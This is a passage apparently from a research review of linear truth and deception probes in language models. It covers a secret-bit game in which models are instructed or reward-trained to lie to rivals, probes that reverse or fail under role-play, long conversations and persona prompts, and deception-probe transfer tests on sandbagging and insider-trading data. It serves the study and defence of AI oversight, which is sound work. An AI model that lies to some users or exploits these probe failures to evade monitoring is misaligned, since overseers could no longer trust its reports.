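The last two models did not reverse the probe. Each gives every rival the same bit, which is false about half the time only because the secret bit is random. The probe may not have reversed because, after training on allies, it picks up both the secret bit and the model's upcoming answer. An answer to rivals that never varies adds the same amount to every score, so only the secret bit affects the ranking. If the answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, the two push the score in opposite directions, and the answer can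 outweigh the bit.

This would also explain an odd result from a version of the game without the letter code, in which an instructed Mistral-7B lied on every rival trial but the probe trained on ally trials still scored 0.970. The model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its answers on the training trials were a poor guide to the truth labels. Testing this explanation would require comparing the probe's scores with the model's actual answers on trials where it did not give the prescribed answer, and Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

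The reversal appears only in later layers. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe's AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Wherever Jayabahu plotted every layer of a model that reversed the probe, the AUROC had reached 1.000 at some earlier layer. Poulis and colleagues found the opposite for negation, where only probes from early layers reversed. A plausible explanation is that the model computes the truth of a negated statement only in later layers, whereas in the game it starts with the truth and then computes the answer.

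Other evidence confirms that a linear probe can predict a model's upcoming answer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would reply "True" or "False". They worked well under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Accuracy peaked at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B.

### Truth as an exclusive-or

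For an ally, the true bit equals the prescribed answer, and for a rival it is the opposite. If the role is 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, truth is therefore the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the role. A linear probe that had access only to these two features would compute

score = *α* × answer + *β* × role + *b*

To rank trials by truth, *α* must be positive for ally trials and negative for rival trials. No choice of weights works for both, so a linear probe that succeeds in both roles must use something else in the activation, such as a direction for the bit itself.

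Flipping the sign of Gemma's ally-trained probe would also give an AUROC of 0.994 on rival trials, but the flipped probe would rank ally trials backwards. If the mixed probe were just this flipped version, the cosine between the directions of the mixed and ally-trained probes would be −1. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine was between 0.53 and 0.59, an angle of 54 to 58 degrees. At layers 4 and 8, it was above 0.9 in all four.

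These angles roughly fit the earlier derivation, in which a difference-of-means probe is *v*_a + *s* *v*_ab after training in one context and *v*_a after balanced training. The cosine between them is 1/√(1 + *s*²), so Gemma's cosine of 0.532 gives *s* ≈ 1.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's 0.583 gives *s* ≈ 1.4. The derivation predicts a reversal when *s* is above 1, as it is for both models. But the Llama-3.1-8B model that always gives rivals the same answer had a cosine of 0.561, and its probe did not reverse. The derivation assumes that the product feature is equally strong in both contexts, which may not hold for a model whose answers to rivals do not depend on the bit.

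Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's AUROCs on unseen ally trials, so the paper does not show directly that one probe works in both roles. The best evidence that the mixed probe is not just detecting the model's reply comes from the constant-answer models. Their replies to rivals contain no information about the bit, yet the probe perfectly ranked rival trials by the bit.

### A bit the model has to work out

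The prompts in the main experiments include the bit, so the mixed probe might be reading a copy of it that the model carried forward. In a further experiment, the model has to infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit depends on the rule as well as the quantities.

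In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. In the reward-trained Gemma, a probe could read a bit stated in the prompt by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could read which quantity was larger and which rule applied, with AUROCs of 1.000. The information needed for the comparison was available, but a linear probe could not combine it until the model had processed it further. A probe trained on two of the four types of story transferred to the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

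The ally-trained probe again fell below chance, though by less, to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. But these models lied to rivals on only 55% and 64% of trials and often gave allies the wrong bit. Three attempts to teach models this version by reinforcement learning failed. So the near-total reversal has appeared only in one game with single-token answers, and only when the prompt states the bit.

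### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts or versions of a model can either train a new probe for each condition or apply one frozen probe to all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights, using the game without the letter code and 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on one reference version and used the other 14 as tests.

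Probes refitted to each version's ally trials had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest under the strictest instruction, to lie to every rival without exception. Both probes classified unseen ally trials perfectly there, but on the rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Many directions can separate the same ally trials, and a small change in the prompt can cause training to produce a very different one.

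Differences in how often the model lied do not explain the spread. Another version of the instruction produced almost the same share of lies (80.3%, compared with 80.5%), and its refitted probe scored 0.998. Across all 12 pairs of versions with similar rates of lying, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs where it could score both versions.

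A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on stated bits to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests only the direction it learned, so it can fail even when refitting would find another direction that works.

Further training can affect both. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested probes that read which task a prompt had assigned to which name. During reinforcement learning on code, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the start and to 0.792 for refitted probes. The fixed direction had become less suitable, but the gap does not show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

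Sometimes a probe needs only a new threshold after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that refitting after an update typically changed AUROC by no more than 0.01, while the frozen probe's false-positive rate drifted from its target. Reporting frozen and refitted scores together, with the false-positive rate, helps show whether a probe needs refitting or only a new threshold.

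### The same ambiguity with ordinary facts

Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion between truth and compliance in Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote questions for which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the answers are "(13)" and "[11]". Of nine probes based on earlier work, eight had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked truth backwards on another of their tests.

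Two of the eight probes had been trained on both affirmative and negated statements, so balancing the data for negation does not remove a confound with compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer, and labelled the candidate answers by whether they were correct. A probe trained on this mixture scored 1.000, while a similar probe trained without those questions and on one fewer topic scored 0.105. They expected this improvement because they had designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from the expected answer in its test data, using a prompt that makes false statements the expected answers.

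The standard instruction-pair probe has a related problem, because its labels record whether the prompt asked for deception. In Jayabahu's game, suppose a model lies to rivals at rate *d*_H under an honest instruction and *d*_D under a deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a share of rival trials equal to

½[(1 − *d*_H) + *d*_D]

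For Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 0.118 and 0.688, the instruction labels and the labels for actual lies agreed on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B obeyed both instructions every time, so the two sets of labels were identical and no test on those trials could separate them. At 99% agreement, it would take about 2,500 trials to get 25 disagreements. When Jayabahu used other wordings that Gemma sometimes disobeyed, probes trained on the instruction labels did not rank actual lies consistently. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one unseen wording and 0.080 for another.

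Training on cases where the labels disagree doesn't always recover the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compared whether an answer was correct with whether the model later said it believed the answer, using maths problems and questions about films with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The test cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, so the two labels were opposites, as on rival trials. Directions trained on correctness in one subject tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in the other subject. This happened in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs for endorsement of 0.567 to 0.874.

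Lu then estimated a direction for correctness by averaging over endorsed and rejected answers. The direction still scored below chance for correctness in every transfer between subjects, from 0.167 to 0.441. In the secret-bit game, the prompt contains the truth, but a model that endorses a wrong answer to a maths problem may not represent the right one at all, or may represent correctness differently in different subjects. Balancing the labels cannot produce a shared direction for correctness if the model doesn't have one.

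### What a score below chance shows

An AUROC reliably below 0.5 means that the activations contain information related to the truth. In the secret-bit game, though, this information could be the lie the model is about to tell, since the opposite of a false bit is the true one. The score alone therefore cannot show whether the model still represents the truth separately from its answer.

A probe trained with truth labels on deceptive examples can show that the truth is still readable, but such examples may not be available for a model that nobody has caught lying. Jayabahu's result also does not explain every published score below chance. Natarajan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.374 for an instruction-pair probe on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Their labels and data differ from those in the secret-bit game, and Jayabahu did not test whether the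 same ambiguity caused their low score.

A model also may not believe or use the information a probe can read. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding or subtracting the mixed probe's direction at layer 32 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In an instructed Gemma, when the true bit was 1, the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, even though it detected truth better.

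*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found something similar in the language model Minerva-7B. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction never restored it, but removing the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11.

A probe can also be right where the model is wrong while using only information that is already in the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that must choose between answers 0 and 1, and always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. The model always chooses answer 0 because it has the higher score, but anyone who can see the score for answer 1 can work out the correct answer every time.

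## How roles and conversations reverse a truth direction

In the secret-bit game, truth probes reversed on models that researchers had instructed or trained to lie to rivals. A conversation can have a similar effect without any instruction to lie. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that separated true from false answers about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. After a role-play about chakras, the direction ranked the same answers in the opposite order, although it still separated true from false answers about general science.

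### Balanced questions and the margin score

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions on each topic, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. The researchers removed ambiguous cases. Because of the rewriting, about half the correct answers are "Yes", so a probe can't succeed by detecting that word. Some questions are about matters that no conversation should affect, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others are about the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

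Lampinen and colleagues put each question at the end of a conversation, followed it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This lets the probe score both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They trained the probe by logistic regression to predict whether an answer was factual, using 90% of the general questions with no conversation beforehand.

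If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin is

margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

where *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *i* and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the other one. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the false answer −1, while for a second question they score 0.5 and 1.5. The margin is 3 − 1 = 2. If a conversation added 4 to all four scores, the margin would still be 2, so a negative margin can't come from a shifted threshold. It means that false answers score higher overall, though a few questions may still have the right order.

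### Opposite day, as a test and as training data

The simplest test used a prompt of three exchanges. In the first, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model plays along by replying that it is not opposite day, so it will not do this. In the other two, the model gives opposite answers, saying that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

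The separation between factual and false answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Both results reappeared, with more noise, in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Lampinen and colleagues suspected the same confound as in the secret-bit game, where the direction represented the expected answer rather than factuality.

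For the remaining experiments, they therefore trained the probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by the facts. Like training on both affirmative and negated statements, this does not remove the products of truth with features that stayed constant during training. One such feature may be the speaker's point of view, because a player of the opposite-day game says false things but presumably still believes the true ones. "True" and "true according to the speaker" therefore match in both halves of the training data.

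### Two replayed conversations

Lampinen and colleagues then gave Gemma two conversations it had not produced, presenting the model's side as Gemma's own. One was a published conversation about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They added this more extreme case because its factual answers are less open to dispute than those about consciousness.

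In both conversations, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracies show:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
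| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

An accuracy of 0% on balanced yes/no questions means the model consistently gave the wrong answer, whereas random answers would have scored near 50%.

The general facts may look slightly more stable than they are, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions inside these conversations. But the ordering of general and topic questions was the same in every layer they analysed. The topic questions reversed as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model, and stayed reversed. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu found reversals only in later layers.

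Length alone can also make a probe less reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on single statements and tested them on conversations in two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes worked well when a conversation ended on the true or false claim but poorly when small talk followed it. Ending every conversation with a fixed request to look for lies restored much of the lost performance. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the problem was that the final tokens differed. This effect is unlikely to explain the reversals in Gemma, because Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at the answer itself, and general questions in the same position did not reverse.

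Who wrote the conversation also matters little. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as possible, the margin reversed in much the same way. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a second test because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right before any conversation.

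Contrast Consistent Search, an unsupervised probing method, did no better. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on the topic questions and sometimes on the general ones.

### Arguments, stories and steering

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues also added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not get back above chance. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions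 correctly.

Fiction had much less effect. After the user had the model write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it barely moved. A story about a language model that shared the tested model's name and became conscious moved the margin more, but far less than the conversations did. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model appears to have made the unusual claims itself, rather than only repeated them.

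The steering experiment used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer and trained to predict whether "Yes" was correct. Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" on chakra questions when there was no conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. The reversal on chakra questions could come from how later layers use the direction, as with SAE features whose effects vary between contexts, so it does not by itself show that the direction's meaning changed.

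Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Each conversation needed its own questions, so they tested only a few conversations and concepts. They measured factuality after the answer was in the text, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers. The steering experiment doesn't resolve this, because it used a different position. Asking a question might also change the role the model is playing. They did not find the mechanism behind the reversals.

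### Three explanations

Within a single conversation about chakras, the same probe ranks answers about general facts, such as facts about sound, correctly but ranks answers about chakras backwards. The conversation therefore doesn't reverse the direction for every statement. The direction's meaning may still have changed, but that change would have to depend on the topic as well as the conversation.

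Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found separate evidence that truth directions rotate with context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, they told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false reply from the activation before a true one. The vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never the same. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vectors more than passages that agreed with it.

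That is a rotation, but a reversal would need angles well above 90 degrees. Each vector also comes from a single statement, so it includes whatever the passage changes about that particular statement. A direction averaged over many statements could be more stable.

A second explanation is that the direction always represented "correct for the current role". When the model answers ordinary questions, its role is a truthful assistant, so the answers that are correct for the role are also true. In the two-sided argument, the speaker's position changes from one message to the next while the facts about the model's consciousness stay the same, which supports this explanation. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a model that writes a story on request is still an assistant. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief for these reasons, and because replaying someone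 else's script has about the same effect as a real conversation.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose a related account based on probability. They argue that probes for correctness, safety and social bias really follow the total probability of all the replies that give the same answer. They trained two probes with correctness as the label, one on pairs where the right answer was more probable than the wrong one and one on pairs where it was less probable. On new questions, the first probe chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the model's own probabilities, and the second chose them less often than the baseline. A probe trained only to rank wrong answers by probability still tended to pick right ones.

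This would explain why margins and answers changed together in the chakra conversation. It might also explain the steering result, in which a vector that Yu and colleagues built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones wherever those had started out more probable. But probability alone does not explain the direction trained on opposite day. Under that prompt, Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, so the false answer was usually the more probable one, yet the training labels marked it as false. If the direction captured anything about a role, it was closer to what the speaker believes than to what the speaker will say.

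"True according to the speaker" could be a stable feature. As with stone ownership in the Othello model, describing the feature differently restores decomposability. This would be of little use for monitoring, because the feature would be high whenever a character said something consistent with its own view, even if it was false.

The remaining explanation is that the model's beliefs have changed. The speed of the changes in the two-sided argument is evidence against this, and so is the partial recovery after one exchange of self-criticism. Neither rules it out, because a belief may reasonably depend on what came earlier in the text.

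To separate these explanations, researchers could train another probe on topic questions asked before and after the conversation, then test it on new ones, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals. If the probe worked both before and after the conversation, the facts about chakras would still be linearly readable, and the original probe would have missed them. Lampinen and colleagues did not train such a probe.

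### Why a belief should depend on earlier sentences

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had already shown that truth probes respond to preceding sentences. In one of their datasets, the text describes a picture that the model isn't given. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis "The children are wet". There is little reason to believe or reject the hypothesis on its own, but the premise makes it very likely.

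A probe that measures beliefs should therefore give something like P(*H* | *Q*), the probability of the hypothesis given the premise, rather than P(*H*). A probe that gave the same score in both cases could not be tracking what the model believes about the children.

On school science questions in Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. A probe trained with premises gave averages of 0.92 after supporting premises and 0.10 after contradicting ones.

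Schouten and colleagues also measured how much their probes responded to irrelevant text, which should not affect a belief. They calculated the error by dividing the change caused by irrelevant text by the change caused by the real premise. For example, if the real premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. For the probe trained without premises, the typical error was 0.90 with an unrelated premise and 1.04 with random characters, so irrelevant text changed the probe's output about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced the errors to 0.58 and 0.52.

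Negated premises are harder to handle because a model can respond to them in two consistent ways. Suppose the text says that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect. A model that follows the text should lower the probability of anything the original premise supported. If the model instead relies on what it learned in training, it should respond as if the text had affirmed the premise. No probe can satisfy both policies at once. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B followed the text more than the base model did.

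Finally, they moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction. Hypotheses that those premises supported became less probable by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more probable. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it evaluates later sentences.

This suggests a way to combine the role and belief explanations. If a model treats the assistant's earlier assertions as true, a probe applied after the chakra conversation may measure how likely a claim is given those assertions. General facts would keep their scores because the conversation is irrelevant to them, and a story would affect scores less because nobody asserts that it is true.

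It is reasonable for a probe's output to depend on earlier text when that text provides evidence, as a description of a picture does about the picture. A chatbot's claims about chakras are not evidence that chakras exist, and a probe that classified them as true because of the context would be a poor lie detector, since it would also classify a new lie as true whenever it was consistent with earlier lies.

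### Role-play with little change in truth readings

Other experiments suggest that a model can play a role without adopting its beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen3 8B play 15 historical characters. The test statements are now known to be false but were plausible to the character, such as the claim, accepted in Darwin's time, that light travels through an invisible ether. System prompts got Llama to identify as the character every time, but barely changed the truth probe's readings. Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on in-character replies also had little effect on the readings.

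Two heavier kinds of training shifted the readings more. Open Character Training trains the model to act on a short document describing a character's outlook. The other kind trains the model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, which makes it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the table, 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is that of true ones, so a shift of 0.28 is just over a quarter of the gap between them. The other columns show how often Llama defended a false claim after a challenge and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

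| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the emergent misalignment row uses different falsehoods and its shift was measured on claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Still, both the behaviour and the probe scores indicate that the ordinary character training was shallow. The two were also weakly correlated across individual statements, with characters more often defending those with higher probe scores.

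The measurements differ from those that showed reversals in Gemma, which may explain the apparent conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed the statement in the user's message, where the character has not asserted it, although they report similar results with the statement in the model's own turn. Their system prompts also describe a character, whereas the replayed conversations contain several turns in which the model has already argued for the false view. They still found a faint version of the same effect, as statements the character would accept scored somewhat higher under every method than equally false ones the character would reject.

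In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in a special tag in the system prompt of Qwen3 8B. They then translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the unmodified model, these words appeared much more often with the false fact than without it. When the model's answers were consistent with the fact, they almost always mentioned where it came from.

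The researchers then trained the model on documents about up to 10,000 other false facts, each with its fact in the tag. On new false facts, words for falsity became about as rare as they were for true facts. The model used the false fact as its own knowledge in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. The absence of words like "false" is weak evidence of belief, and the researchers define belief as behaving as if the fact were true. But the unmodified model's activations are evidence against the idea that a claim in the prompt is enough to change what a model believes.

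### Eight probes and fifteen anti-factual personas

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes track the beliefs of the character a model plays or those of the underlying assistant. They collected 8,916 replies from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to 1,486 questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character whose beliefs conflict with the facts. Five characters came from real life, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a wizard from *Harry Potter*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character but didn't tell the model how to answer the question.

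In these data, the system prompt alone reveals which replies are false, so a probe could score well by detecting the words "staunch conspiracy theorist". The researchers therefore built a second test in which both the true and the false reply come after the character's prompt. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the conspiracy theorist gives the assistant's denial in one example and claims that the landing was staged in the other.

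Three further tests put truth in conflict with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model assigns them much higher probability than right ones. In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows replies that disagree with her. The compliance test is the bracket test described earlier.

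The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. It covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
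| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, main axis of the differences | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
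| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat statements plus demands for wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes scored well with separate prompts, but several lost much of their accuracy when both replies followed the character's prompt. The standard deception probe, a logistic regression trained on instruction pairs, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328.

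The probes fail mainly when the true reply is the one that doesn't suit the prompt. When both replies followed the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the standard probe 0.819, so text that the model would not have written itself is not enough to explain these drops.

Of the earlier probes, the one trained on paired replies to the same prompt held up best. The honest and dishonest replies in each pair had the same system prompt, so the probe could not learn to use it as a clue.

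On the same topics as the chat-statement probe, adding the questions that demand a wrong answer raised the AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. Some of the earlier failures had a simpler cause, the choice of token. Applying the bare-statement probe to the token that marks the end of the turn, rather than to the last token of the statement, raised its score from 0.607 to 0.898.

The failures also occurred in the two Gemma models and were often worse. Under the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 in Gemma 4 31B. Its worst result in each model was for a fictional character, and the lowest was 0.693, for the wizard in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three of the further tests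 but only 0.171 under the shared prompt, so some other confound must affect its score there.

A linear probe can usually still detect the assistant's view while the model plays someone who denies it. This is evidence against a general change of belief during role-play, and it suggests that many reversals come from the probes' training data. But the new probe depends on a demand for false answers, which closely resembles the opposite-day prompt, and that prompt did not keep the probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained on the same model, Gemma 3 27B, from reversing.

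Several differences could explain this. Von Klinski and colleagues read their probe at the end-of-turn token after full-sentence replies in one-turn conversations, while the replayed conversations were longer and the probe read a single "Yes" or "No". They also discarded questions that the default assistant got wrong, whereas Gemma missed 22% of the chakra questions before the conversation began. Neither team tested the new probe on the replayed conversations, so it is unknown whether it would still rank the chakra answers correctly after the model had defended the false ones for several turns.

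## One direction for deception, several, or a graded range

By adding the right training data, von Klinski and colleagues got one linear probe to work across characters, demands for wrong answers and formatting instructions. Llama-3.3-70B may have a single truth direction that earlier training sets had missed, or the new data may simply have covered the test cases. Researchers disagree about how general such directions are. Suppose that a probe trained on one kind of data, *i*, learns the direction

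*w*ᵢ = *g* + *p*ᵢ

where *g* is the same for every kind of data and *p*ᵢ is specific to one. If the model has one general direction, the specific parts are small and a probe trained on any kind of data works on the others. If each task has its own direction, *g* is zero. On the graded view, there are also parts that several kinds of data share and others lack, so transfer works between some pairs and fails between others.

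### Evidence for one direction

The best-known evidence for a general direction is the transfer from instruction pairs to insider trading that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported.

According to *Rift* (2026), a deception probe can transfer between models. Activations from different models have different lengths and coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another. *Rift* therefore replaces each activation with a list of its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Models that arrange texts similarly produce similar lists. Linear probes on these lists transferred across model families and across ways of eliciting lies. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

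These scores show that the probe doesn't depend on English words. But a probe that detected something else accompanying the lies in every language, such as an instruction to lie, would transfer equally well. Length may also explain part of the transfer, since a control for it gave mixed results across model families.

### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion about correctness. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's own answer was right. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

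Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, but usually failed to transfer between those datasets and the ones on biology or maths. The cosine between two probes was below 0.5 for most pairs and above 0.7 for the two most similar datasets. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate a substantial shared component.

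Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of exactly zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. This small overlap is weaker evidence for several directions than it seems. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning and many carry overlapping information, so two probes could use different coordinates to detect much the same thing.

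Azizian and colleagues trained probes on mixtures of six datasets and tested them on the seventh. These probes did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. The researchers also tried a weighted sum of the other six datasets' individual probes, which did worse too, even though they chose the weights using labels from the seventh dataset. A classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe.

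Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem either. The aim was to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. An unadjusted probe accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious calibration method reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

These results are about errors, which need not involve lying. An error probe may pick up signs of faulty reasoning, which could easily differ between arithmetic and biology. Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit for true and false statements. When judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, transfer accuracy could fall to chance, even though the facts came from a familiar subject.

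Smaller models also have directions for correctness that look separate. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated these directions by averaging the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over fifty multiple-choice questions. In two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions had cosines below 0.15 with one another. The science direction still transferred to related subjects, where choosing answers with it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities. It failed only on the misconceptions. Sampling noise also makes directions estimated from fifty questions look closer to perpendicular than they are.

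One researcher trained deception probes on the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released, using five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Within a dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. When probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, the average over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly below chance. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

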